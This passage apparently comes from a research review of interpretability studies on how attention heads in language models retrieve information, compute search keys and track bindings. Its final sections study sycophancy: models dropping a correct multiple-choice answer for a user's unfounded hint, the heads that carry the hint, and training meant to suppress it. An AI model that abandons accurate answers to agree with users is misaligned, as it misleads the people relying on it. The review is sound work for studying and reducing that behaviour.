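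To calculate the score, researchers need to know only which document is relevant, and the model doesn't have to repeat any of it. Zhang and colleagues used 70 realistic questions about long texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top 32 heads by this measure reduced success on the needle test to almost zero. Removing the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' measure reduced it much less, even though that measure comes from the needle test.

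Only eight heads appear in both lists of 32. Two random lists of that size, drawn from 1,024 heads, would share one on average, so the measures are related but mostly identify different heads.

The new score matters for accounts based on head pairs because it covers every token of the question, not just the position where the model writes. A head can score well by moving information from the document to the question, where later heads can use it. Some query-focused heads may therefore be earlier heads in a circuit, which would help explain why removing them does so much damage. Zhang and colleagues didn't test what information these heads pass on or which components receive it.

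### Measuring what a head writes

The text that identifies the relevant passage sometimes differs from the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" but writes information that favours the name "Yuki". This head would get no credit under Wu and colleagues' score, because the attended word and the written word differ.

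Gema and colleagues instead calculate how much a head's output from each position j directly raises the logit of the right answer:

φⱼ = αⱼ (u · W_O vⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the head's attention to position j, vⱼ is the value there, W_O is the head's output matrix, and u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. The method sums φ over the needle and subtracts the amount expected from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives it 8% and contributes 1.3.

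One test of the score used questions that can't be answered by copying the words they ask about. ROUGE-L rates how closely the wording of the model's answer matches the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads from Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000, while removing 50 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method left it at 0.292. The model could still recall stored facts and do simple arithmetic.

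Much of the improvement comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text. When Gema and colleagues kept this comparison but measured only attention, removing 50 heads from Qwen3-8B lowered the result to 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better than the full score, with 20 heads removed lowering the result to 0.118 rather than 0.369. What a head writes is useful information, but including it in the score doesn't improve the ranking of heads in every model.

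The score also has the opposite limitation from the query-focused one, because it measures only direct effects and can't detect a head that works entirely through later heads. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the score's top ten. They call the heads a "collectively causal retrieval circuit", but their evidence shows only that the heads matter as a group. They didn't map the connections that would make the group a circuit in the sense of the earlier path-patching studies.

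### Different heads for different tokens

All these methods produce a fixed list of heads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied Wu and colleagues' two conditions separately at each token the model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the conditions at each token, with a standard deviation of almost 8. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 238 met them at least once during generation.

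The active heads changed quickly. Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of heads as the number in both divided by the number in either. Overlap between neighbouring tokens averaged 0.28, so if 13 heads were active at each token, roughly six would carry over to the next. Overlap with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores was 0.35, or between eight and nine of the 13.

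These results show how much a fixed list of heads leaves out. They are consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that 25% to 52% of heads occasionally copy needle tokens but score below 0.1. The exact turnover is less meaningful, because a head counts as active only when the right token gets more of its attention than any other, so a change from 49% to 51% can switch it from inactive to active.

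To test whether the changing heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads were copying at a given step, then removed those heads and generated the token again. This hurt performance far more than removing a similar number of heads from the fixed list. As they removed more heads, others from the fixed list became active, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% by the time they had removed 20.

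The comparison is biased towards the changing set, because Lin and colleagues chose it after seeing which heads were copying the token they were testing. It still makes a fixed pair unlikely to explain every word of a long answer. Different heads could cooperate in the same way at each step, but Lin and colleagues looked only for the later heads.

### Restoring heads in a damaged model

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) tested connections between retrieval heads more directly in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They studied quantisation, which rounds a model's internal numbers to reduce computation. Rounding activations to four bits lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on lists of 16 random key-value pairs from 52.4% to 41.6%.

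They then restored parts of the rounded model to their original values and measured how much of the lost log-probability of the right answer came back:

recovery = (restored − rounded) / (original − rounded)

A recovery of 0 means a restoration didn't help, and 1 means it repaired all the damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu restored the 30 most promising heads together, then tested the top 12 individually. They also used path patching between these heads, patching queries and keys together and values separately. They ran the same tests on induction.

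| Task | Single heads that helped | Head-to-head paths that helped | Recovery from 30 heads together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | 0 of 12 | 0 of 122 | 0.71 |
| Induction | 7 of 12 | 6 of 120 | 0.56 |

For retrieval, the 95% interval around 0.71 is 0.57 to 0.84. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B gave similar results. Recoveries from 30 heads were 0.74 and 0.59, respectively, and neither model had a helpful head-to-head path.

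Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that induction has a sparse circuit and that damage to retrieval comes from heads collectively. The contrast between single heads is clear, but the evidence from the induction paths is only suggestive, because about three of the 120 paths would appear to help by chance. Several of the induction paths do run from an early head into the queries and keys of later heads, as the usual account of induction predicts.

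If one pair of heads carried most of the damaged information, restoring what the earlier head sends to the later one should have helped. The result is therefore evidence against a dominant pair among the 12 heads tested.

This result doesn't rule out pairs in general. If rounding damages both the query and the keys that a later head needs, restoring only one may not help, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. Many pairs working in parallel could also produce the result. If 30 heads shared a recovery of 0.71 equally, each would contribute only about 0.024, and 500 test lists may be too few to detect an effect that small.

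The restored heads also still send their output into a rounded model. Half of the 12 retrieval heads helped when Sathyanarayanan and Xu restored only their direct contribution to the final logits. Restoring those heads' full output gave no reliable gain, perhaps because damaged later components did not process the changed input properly.

A more basic limit is that the experiment traces the damage from rounding, not retrieval itself. The rounded model still answers 41.6% of the questions correctly, so much of its retrieval mechanism still works. The experiment can't detect a connection that survives rounding, because restoring it changes nothing. The path tests would also miss an earlier head outside the top 12. Path patching between matched lists in the original model would avoid the first problem, especially if it targeted the positions where each pair ends.

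Even the set of 30 heads depends on how the model is damaged. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error in Qwen3-4B with random noise of the same size, restoring the top 30 heads recovered −0.08 of the gap, with a wide interval around zero. Restoring the top 100 recovered 1.54 of the gap, more than the noise had removed.

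## Questions whose search key must first be computed

Suppose a prompt contains the facts "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", followed by the question "where is the ball?" The question mentions the ball, but the fact that holds the answer mentions Alice instead. The model needs two lookups, and it can't start the second until the first has produced the name "Alice". That name is the search key, which is different from the key vectors inside an attention head.

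A head can find "garden" only if its query already represents Alice, so an earlier component has to supply the name through query composition. Researchers study this step by checking what information the final position holds just before the second lookup and which components use it.

### Moving an unfinished answer into another story

At that point, the final position might hold the answer, the search key, or a pointer to the row of the prompt that contains the right fact. Within a single story, all three lead to the same answer. To distinguish them, Kale and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from one story, the donor, into another, the recipient.

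In the donor prompt, the ball belongs to Alice, and Alice is in the office, according to row 14 of the list of facts. The recipient prompt has 17 facts, and its question is about a pen, which is in the bedroom. Its facts place Alice in the garden, Carol in the hall and, in row 14, Bob in the kitchen. The copied state enters the recipient at the layer it came from, and the model then finishes the recipient prompt as usual.

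| What the copied state carries | Place it should favour |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The search key, Alice | Garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen |
| None of these | Hall |

The recipient contains no location for the ball's owner, so copying only the word "ball" would not lead the model to answer "garden". Most of the measurements used letter codes and two-digit numbers instead of names and places, so the model had little chance of guessing the answer from ordinary associations.

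For each place c, the test measures how much the transplant changes its logit:

Δℓ(c) = logit of c with the transplant − logit of c without it

The key effect compares the change for the search key's place with the change for the hall, which no account predicts. Two similar differences measure the pull of the row and of the donor's answer:

key effect = Δℓ(garden) − Δℓ(hall)

position effect = Δℓ(kitchen) − Δℓ(hall)

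donor-answer effect = Δℓ(office) − Δℓ(hall)

Suppose the transplant raises the logit of the garden by 1.8, the kitchen by 1.0, the hall by 0.7 and the office by 0.6. Subtracting the hall's change from the other three gives a key effect of 1.1 (garden), a position effect of 0.3 (kitchen) and a donor-answer effect of −0.1 (office). The subtraction is needed because a transplanted state can raise the logits of all the places at once. Here, that general rise accounts for 0.7 of the kitchen's 1.0, so most of the kitchen's increase has nothing to do with row 14.

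The first two of these invented results are close to the real averages in Nvidia's hybrid model Nemotron-H-8B, where the key effect was 1.13 and the position effect 0.36, measured just before the last attention layer. A key effect of 1.13 means the transplant roughly triples the odds of the garden relative to the hall. The places rotated through the roles across the 200 stories, so a general preference for one place can't explain the result.

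### How well the search key directs the answer

In a test called rebinding, Kale and colleagues kept the donor state fixed and changed the place given for Alice in the recipient. They measured how often her new place had the highest logit among seven candidates. A second test, row mismatch, put a different person's fact in the row that the donor had used, so that the search key and the row corresponded to different facts.

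| How often Alice's place came first | Nemotron-H | Granite-H | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding | 86% | 71% | 67% |
| Row mismatch | 39% | 35% | 28% |
| Chance | 14% | 14% | 14% |

In the rebinding result, the same copied state led to different places in different recipients, so the state's main content cannot be a finished answer. Alice still directs the lookup when the row points elsewhere, but much less reliably, which suggests that the row also matters.

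Another test replaced the donor with one that shared only one item with the original. In Nemotron-H, donors that shared only the search key made Alice's place 3.42 times as likely relative to the recipient's other candidates. Donors that shared only the answer or only the row made her place less likely relative to those candidates.

Other models rely more on the row. In Qwen2.5-7B, a standard transformer, the key and position effects were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.87. The larger Qwen2.5-14B relied more on the row than on the key in the letter-code task.

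### The heads that turn Alice into a place

Repeating the transplant at every layer shows where the model turns the search key into an answer. In Nemotron-H, the key effect grows until the input of layer 40, the last attention layer. One layer later, the key effect is gone and the donor-answer effect has risen sharply. A state copied before layer 40 makes the model look up Alice in the new story, while a state copied after it pushes the model towards the old answer, the office.

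After the conversion, a simple linear probe could still identify the search key from the residual stream in 62% to 86% of cases across the 12 models, compared with 33% by chance. But Nemotron-H has no remaining attention layer that could use it.

Nemotron-H has 52 layers, 28 of which move information between positions, and only four of those use attention. These four account for 95% of the rise in the donor-answer effect, which agrees with the earlier evidence that hybrids use attention for the final lookup. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the rise is spread over layers 16 to 24, and no single layer accounts for more than 35% of it. The largest increase is at layer 16, which also contains Bick and colleagues' Gather Head. That may be a coincidence, since the transplant acts at the final position and the Gather Head is supposed to work at line breaks.

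Kale and colleagues then used separate examples to choose eight of the 32 heads in layer 40 of Nemotron-H, and recorded how the transplant changed each head's output. They either added those changes to an otherwise normal recipient or made the transplant while holding the heads at their normal outputs. The table shows how far Alice's place rose above the average of two other places.

| What changed in the recipient | Advantage of Alice's place, in logits |
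|---|---|
| The whole state | 1.14 |
| Only the eight chosen heads | 1.18 |
| Only the other 24 heads | 0.17 |
| The whole state, with the eight heads held at normal | 0.09 |

Eight heads therefore reproduce nearly all of the effect, and little of it remains without them. Equivalent sets of eight accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect in Nemotron-3 Nano and 69% to 75% in Granite-H. In all three models, the chosen heads outperformed every random set of eight they were compared with.

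The heads must be using the search key to read the recipient's own facts, as the later head in a pair would, rather than passing on something they had computed in the donor story. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs from the donor prompt, the advantage of Alice's place disappeared.

Recurrent layers perform part of the earlier head's function. In Nemotron-H, replacing the final-position outputs of three such layers with outputs from a story about Bob reduced the lookup of Alice to 10% of its normal strength, while replacing those of three comparison layers reduced it to 72%. But the first replacement brought the lookup of Bob to only 31% of full strength, and the comparison replacement brought it to 26%. Information about the search key is probably spread over many recurrent layers, although Granite-H depends heavily on one.

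This experiment doesn't identify the component that first computed the name. Attention is a good candidate because in all five hybrids that alternate attention with recurrent layers, the probe's ability to read the search key rose most across an attention layer.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Nemotron-H has five more recurrent layers after layer 40, each with a memory of the earlier tokens, so any of them could in principle look up Alice without attention. To test this, Kale and colleagues kept the question about Alice's ball but replaced these memories at the final position with memories from another prompt.

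One experiment compared two replacements, both taken from prompts that asked about Carol's cup, which was in the hall. In the first prompt, Alice was in the garden and Bob was in the kitchen. In the second, Alice was in the kitchen and Bob was in the garden. If the late layers look up Alice in memory, the second replacement should favour the kitchen. If they just pass on the answer to the prompt the replacement came from, both replacements should favour the hall.

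The second replacement multiplied the probability of the kitchen relative to the garden by 2.7 in Nemotron-H, and the kitchen gained in all 200 stories. Three other hybrids showed the same effect, with factors as low as 1.3. In both models tested, the answer still followed Alice when the rows were rearranged so that her new place stood in another person's row.

This second route usually changes the odds without changing the answer, because attention has already made the garden much more likely. If the garden is 20 times as likely as the kitchen, cutting those odds by a factor of 2.7 still leaves it about seven times as likely. When the researchers skipped the last attention layer's update at the final position, the share of stories in which the memory's place ranked first rose by 22 percentage points. On ordinary prompts, replacing the outputs of the five late layers with averages lowered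 Nemotron-H's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, from 69.8%.

Three of the seven hybrids showed no such effect, and in Nemotron-H it disappeared when room numbers replaced the places. Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference, because Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 retrieves from its late memory and the 12-billion-parameter model it was distilled from does not. Attention heads do most of the retrieval in these tests, but a list of heads would leave out a second way that some models retrieve information.

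### A circuit for swapped boxes

A search key can also change partway through a prompt. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the items in Box S and Box R, and the question is what Box R contains. The answer is the sock, but the only sentence that mentions the sock puts it in Box S.

A model could update its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads the swap. Alternatively, it could leave the original record alone and, when the question comes, look for the item that started in Box S. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, argue for the second account. They assume that each box and its original item share an internal label, called a binding ID. If the pairs have IDs 0, 1 and 2, the swap changes the search as follows:

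0 → 1, 1 → 0, 2 → 2

To answer a question about Box R, the model starts with ID 0, then searches for ID 1 instead and finds the sock at its first mention in the prompt.

Patching the residual stream gave some support for this. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the final position, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. Patching the full stop after the swap affected the answer about only one box, while patching the colon at the end of the prompt affected the answers about all three. This comparison is not decisive, because the final position must eventually hold the answer under either account, and a complete updated record might be spread over several tokens rather than stored at the full stop.

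Oh and Demberg found the heads involved by path patching backwards from the output, testing queries and values separately. The table lists the groups of heads they kept in Gemma-2-9B after removing those that contributed little.

| Group | Heads | Proposed function | What it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | Passes on information about the swap | Queries of group C |
| C | 9 | Finds the updated binding | Values of group B |
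| B | 17 | Supplies the address of the right item | Queries of group A |
| A | 11 | Fetches the item | The output |

These 38 entries are 5.7% of the model's 672 heads, and one head appears in both A and C. When all other heads were replaced by their average outputs, the circuit chose the right item on 89% of 300 new prompts. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of heads of the same size scored 34%, about what guessing among three items would give.

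The circuit usually chooses the right item, but by a smaller margin than the full model. On average, the right item leads the other candidates by 2.76 logits in the circuit and 8.87 in the full model. The search also can't show how many stages there are, because Oh and Demberg took the five roles from an earlier study of entity tracking and always searched for five groups, even though the earliest one, E, had no heads left in Gemma-2-9B.

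A separate test supports the distinction between address and content. The researchers copied only a group's attention pattern into the original prompt from another prompt, in which the right item was first in the list. Copying group B's pattern raised the logit of "rabbit", the first item in the original prompt, by 6.79, but raised that of "egg", the first item in the other prompt, by only 0.26. Group B therefore determines where the model reads. Copying group A's pattern raised the "rabbit" logit by 2.17, so the heads that fetch the item also have some influence over its address.

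Oh and Demberg also tested whether group B finds the address by matching binding IDs. They estimated the average difference between the vectors for two IDs, then used it to shift the queries from one ID to the other. This moved attention towards the other item and raised that item's logit by 4.25 relative to the original answer's. Shifting the keys had a similar effect. When they shifted both so that the query matched the original item again, attention returned almost to normal. This is good evidence for matching, because two changes that each redirect attention would not be expected to cancel otherwise. However, an effect of 1.57 logits on the answer remained, compared with 0.48 for a random shift.

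The method also found circuits in Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models, but the details differed. In the Llama models, shifting the queries did little, and shifting both queries and keys did not cancel the effect of shifting the keys. In all three models, copying group A's attention patterns from the other prompt raised the logit of that prompt's item. This is hard to interpret, because an attention pattern contains no item and that item doesn't appear in the original prompt.

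The circuit for Llama-3.1-8B has 40 of the model's 1,024 heads and reaches 84% accuracy. It includes L17H24, Bick and colleagues' Aggregate Head, but not their Gather Head, L16H22. L17H24 is in group B, which supplies an address to other heads, but Bick and colleagues describe it as copying the answer. Either the head does different things on different tasks, or not every head in group B supplies an address. Path patching from L17H24 alone on both tasks would help show which is true.

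### Pointers to a position

Groups B and A divide the work in a way that resembles the lookback mechanism, which *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identified in Llama-3-70B and two other models. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to content the model may need later. The other, the pointer, sits at the position where the model will use that content. An attention head matches the pointer in its query with the address in its key and copies the content, called the payload. An induction head needs only one copy, the mark on the following token, because its query comes directly from the current token.

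The stories in this study have two characters who each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. One lookback uses the character and container to find the label of the right drink, and another uses that label to find the drink. The label is the search key, and the model has to compute it even though the question names both the character and the container.

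The strongest evidence comes from a transplant between two stories. In the original, the first drink was beer and the right answer was coffee, the second drink. In the other story the right answer was tea, the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the final position's state from the second story into the original, the result depended on the layer:

- Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. The state must have carried a pointer to the first drink.
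- After layer 56, the model answered "tea". By then the state carried the drink itself.

These patches replaced the residual stream or part of it, so they show when the second lookup happens but not which heads perform it. Because the experiment used only two drinks, it also can't show how well a positional pointer works in a longer list.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 entries and found that position alone isn't enough. One of their prompts says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. They copied in the final state from a prompt in which Ann came second and loved pie, and which asked what Ann loves. Three mechanisms then predict different answers:

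- A positional mechanism looks for the second entry and finds jam.
- A lexical mechanism looks for the entry with Ann and finds ale.
- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the word "pie" itself.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer comes before the queried word in the context, as when the prompt says "Tim loves tea" and then asks "Who loves tea?" The attention mask prevents "Tim" from receiving information about "tea", so a later head can't find Tim by searching for "tea". An earlier step has to find the entry and produce a pointer to Tim. To check that this pointer differs from a finished answer, the researchers copied in a pointer to a word that was absent from the original prompt. The model didn't produce that word, but it did when they copied the state one layer later.

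In lists of 20, the position determined the answer almost alone for the first and last entries, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the logit of the item in entry i as the sum of three terms:

logit(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ is larger in the middle of the list, so the positional signal there spreads to neighbouring entries. The learned weights w_lex and w_ref depend on the entry.

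For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that always chose the positional entry scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every entry the same probability. Removing the lexical term lowered the score most when the answer came last in its entry, and removing the reflexive term lowered it most when the answer came first.

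The same mixture appeared in nine models from three families, although the researchers fitted the formula to only two of them. The mixture also helps explain why models answered with Alice's place less often under row mismatch. The name and the row normally support the same answer, but in that test they support different ones.

### Queries that describe a category

Sometimes the search key is a description. If a prompt lists several objects and asks for the fruit, the word "fruit" may not appear in the list. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose queries encode the category. They took these queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list first.

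This is unusually direct evidence about a later head's query, because the patch leaves the list and its keys unchanged. The query still worked in 80% of cases when the first list contained no fruit, so it doesn't simply contain the old answer. Swapping the keys of the fruit and an unrelated object made the model choose the unrelated object in 78% of cases, which shows that the keys carry the information the query matches.

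The 79 filter heads for this task are less than 2% of the model's heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented them from reading the list from the final position, accuracy on questions the model normally answered correctly fell to 22.5%. Blocking the same number of random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. Accuracy at counting the matching items fell much less, to 89.8%, when they blocked the 64 heads found for that task. The heads for choosing an object were also almost useless for finding a word that rhymes, so they handle meaning better than sound. The researchers did not trace which earlier components build the query.

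An abstract rule can direct retrieval in a similar way. In Wessel's pattern task, Gemma 2-2B received the same unfinished prompt each time, containing only A and B. When activations from another prompt were patched in, the model chose A or B according to that prompt's rule. Patching both the earlier heads that continue the pattern and the retrieval heads raised accuracy on the A-B-A rule from 1% to 56%. Patching the retrieval heads alone raised it to only 18%, so most of the gain required patching the earlier heads too.

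The filter heads' queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. In that order, the model can check each item as it reads and mark the ones that match. Sen Sharma and colleagues moved such a mark to an item that matched neither the original question nor the patched one, and the model chose that item. This resembles the "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues found on multiple-choice options in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The filter heads don't switch off completely, however, since queries taken from question-first prompts still selected the right item in 40% of cases when the researchers inserted them into question-last ones.

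## How suggested answers reach the output in multiple-choice questions

A model that correctly picks option D on a science question will often switch to B if the user adds "I think the answer is B", even though the remark contains no evidence. This is a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Gemma-2-2b often followed a hint even when the user admitted knowing nothing about the topic and almost certainly being wrong. With that hint, it picked the suggested option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without a hint.

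In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, published in October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested four kinds of hint: a user's suggestion, an invented earlier turn in which the model gave the hinted answer, an irrelevant fact about the hinted option, and a worked example that repeats the question with the wrong label. In most models, they traced all four largely to the same few heads. Some of these heads, which they call readers, attend to the hinted letter. Others, called writers, strongly affect the answer but attend mostly elsewhere. The evidence that readers pass the hint to writers, as their names suggest, is weak.

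### Ranking heads by the answers they restore

Gupta and colleagues ran each question with and without the hint and collected the flips, where the model changed from the right answer to the hinted one. In the hinted run, they replaced one head's output at the final position with its output from the run without the hint. They ranked the heads by how many flips this reversed, then patched the top-ranked heads at the same time, mostly on flips they hadn't used for the ranking.

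| Model | Flips reversed by top 8 heads | Flips reversed by top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the flips. In Gemma-2-2b, seven heads reversed 80%, but this test used only 20 flips, all from users' suggestions. The heads involved overlap substantially across kinds of hint. When the researchers left one kind out of the ranking, the top eight heads still reversed 81% to 98% of its flips in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B.

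These figures don't show that the heads carry hints, because heads that write answers to all multiple-choice questions would also score well on every kind of hint. In the run without the hint, such a head writes the correct answer, so patching its output supplies that answer directly. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with these general answer-writing heads. Llama's most important writer, L17H24, is in fact the head that Bick and colleagues call the Aggregate Head.

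### What makes a head a reader

A head counts as a reader if its strongest attention from the final position falls most often on the hinted letter. But that letter also labels an option and usually appears in the instructions. A head might attend to B because the model is about to answer B, as a correct letter head does. In two models, when there was no hint and the model chose the letter that a hint would have named, the readers still attended most to that letter on 22% to 47% of questions. When the model answered correctly, they did so on 4%.

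Most readers also have little effect on the answer. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, patching the listed readers individually reversed almost no flips, and the same was true of two of the three readers in Llama. In another test, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama's base model eight ordinary dialogue turns, which made it more responsive to hints in chat format. Patching three readers and three writers together reversed 53% of the resulting flips, while patching the writers alone reversed 48% and the readers alone 2%. If the writers depended on these readers for the hint, patching the readers should have reset the writers too.

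Layer order rules out most of the possible connections from readers to writers in Llama. The three readers are in layers 16, 18 and 20, and the writers are in layers 15 and 17. Only the reader in layer 16 comes before any writer, and the only writer it can feed is L17H24.

### Freezing the writers

Gemma-2-2b is a better candidate because three of its readers, in layers 13 and 14, come before all three writers. It is also the only model in which Gupta and colleagues tested the connection. They replaced the three early readers' outputs with those from the run without the hint, then repeated this while freezing the writers' outputs at their values from the hinted run. They did the same with three random heads from layers 13 to 18.

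| Heads patched | Flips reversed with writers free to change | Flips reversed with writers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Three early readers | 17 of 76 | 1 of 76 |
| Three random heads | 10 of 76 | 3 of 76 |

Freezing the writers also eliminated seven of the ten reversals from random heads, so the writers pass on the effects of other heads too. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the path is not specific to readers, although the readers' result alone would suggest that nearly all their influence passes through the writers. The difference between the readers' 17 reversals and the random heads' 10 could also be due to chance. And 59 flips survived when the three readers were patched, so these heads can't be the only route for the hint.

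The random set may have been unusual. Its three heads reversed 13% of flips, while random sets of seven heads reversed an average of 4% in another test on this model. The set may have included heads that carry the hint, so the test needs more random sets.

Counting flipped answers could also overstate the writers' role. Frozen writers still support the hinted letter, so a reader that acts by another route might reduce that letter's lead without changing the answer. Path patching from each reader to each writer's query, with the change measured in logits, would show this partial effect.

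### Separating the hint from the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for two groups of heads. In one example, the right answer is option D, helium. In one altered prompt, the user suggests option B, hydrogen. Another contains no suggestion but swaps the letters for helium and hydrogen, so B is now correct. Both changes move the model's answer from D to B.

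They then copied activations from the original prompt into each altered one. A head that carries the hint should matter only in the first case, while a head that writes answers should matter in both. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying the residual stream at the final position began to restore the original answer around layer 12 when the prompt contained a hint. When the letters had been swapped, it had almost no effect until layer 17.

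Individual heads showed a similar division. Opinion heads, in layers up to 16, mattered mainly when there was a hint, while answer retrieval heads, in layer 17 and above, mattered with or without one. Patching the four most influential opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, so it can't raise accuracy by supplying the right answer. Removing one opinion head raised accuracy on hinted prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on prompts without a hint by at most 6 points. Some heads before the final lookup therefore carry the suggestion.

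These heads also respond when the user describes the suggested answer instead of naming its letter. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element, eight of the top ten heads were the same. To find out whether the heads carry the suggested answer itself, Chen and colleagues moved head outputs between unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong suggestion. An answer retrieval head's output made the first question's suggested answer much more likely in the second question. An opinion head's output had about one-fifth of that effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, and that later heads must use it to look up the answer.

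This would make an opinion head similar to the heads that supply a search key or pointer. But Chen and colleagues show only that the opinion heads act earlier, not which answer-retrieval heads use their output. Other kinds of pressure can involve different heads. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, only four of the top ten early heads were the same, and several of the others seemed to suppress the original correct answer.

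The writer heads in Llama probably include both kinds, because L17H24 is in the range of the answer retrieval heads and L15H8 and L15H11 are in the range of the opinion heads.

### What L17H24 writes

Sun and colleagues studied L17H24 in Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the Llama model in the other two studies. In a run with a persuasive passage, they replaced only this head's attention pattern with the one from a run without the passage. This raised the right option's probability by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 when they replaced the head's whole output. Persuasion therefore affects this head mainly by changing where it attends.

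L17H24, the most important writer, does fetch content, since it copies the identity of the option it attends to. It is probably classed as a writer because it attends to the line break at the end of an option, and only heads that attend to the option's letter are classed as readers.

The redirection starts in earlier layers, where heads attend to key words in the persuasive passage and change the representations of the option tokens. When Sun and colleagues patched those layers while keeping L17H24's attention fixed, the answers changed much less. This is better evidence of a connection than the freezing test on Gemma, and the connection is through key composition.

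Because of the attention mask, this route works only if the passage comes before the options. A hint placed after the options has to act at the final position, for example by changing L17H24's query. Gupta and colleagues patched heads only at the final position, so they could have missed heads that mark the options.

### The heads before post-training

Llama-3.1-8B follows suggested answers even before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant and that people often blame for sycophancy. In plain text, a format both versions can use, the base model switched to the hinted answer on 75% of 173 questions and the assistant on 58%. In chat format, on the 40 hinted questions that both versions could answer without the hint, the base model never switched, while the assistant did so 48% of the time. The chat result seems to support blaming post-training, but the base model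 rarely answers correctly in that format, so it has few correct answers to switch from.

To test whether hint-following came from post-training changes to the reader and writer heads, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an assistant trained from the same base model. The assistant then gave the hinted answer 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. Changes to these weights therefore don't explain why the assistant follows hints in chat format. The copied heads still received inputs from layers that post-training had changed, so those inputs could explain it.

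Following hints in chat format can be a side effect of learning to act as an assistant, and very little training is enough to produce it. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint. In chat format, the model then gave the hinted answer 86% to 94% of the time. Patching the eight heads they had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips to the hinted answer.

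Chen and colleagues make the most direct comparison by patching heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama. Nine of the top ten answer retrieval heads were the same in both versions and had nearly equal effects. Seven of the top ten opinion heads were also the same, but the instruction-tuned model's strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Post-training seems to strengthen the signal from the hint while leaving the final lookup mostly unchanged.

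Comparing Tulu-3-8B before and after a later stage of training gives more evidence against the readers' importance. That stage, reinforcement learning, made the model more responsive to hints. Gupta and colleagues scaled each version's attention to the hint so that its readers attended to the hinted letter about as much as the other version's did. When they did this by scaling attention in the six layers below the readers, each version's responsiveness moved almost all the way to the other's. Scaling only the reader heads also matched the readers' attention, but didn't move either version's behaviour towards the other's.

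### Training a model to ignore hints

If several kinds of hint use the same heads, one fix might work for all of them. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four methods that train a model to respond the same way with and without a hint. They match the answer text (BCT), the residual stream (ACT), the attention patterns (AttCT), or how often the model gives the hinted letter (RMCT). All the training hints were user suggestions placed before the question, and 80% of them were wrong.

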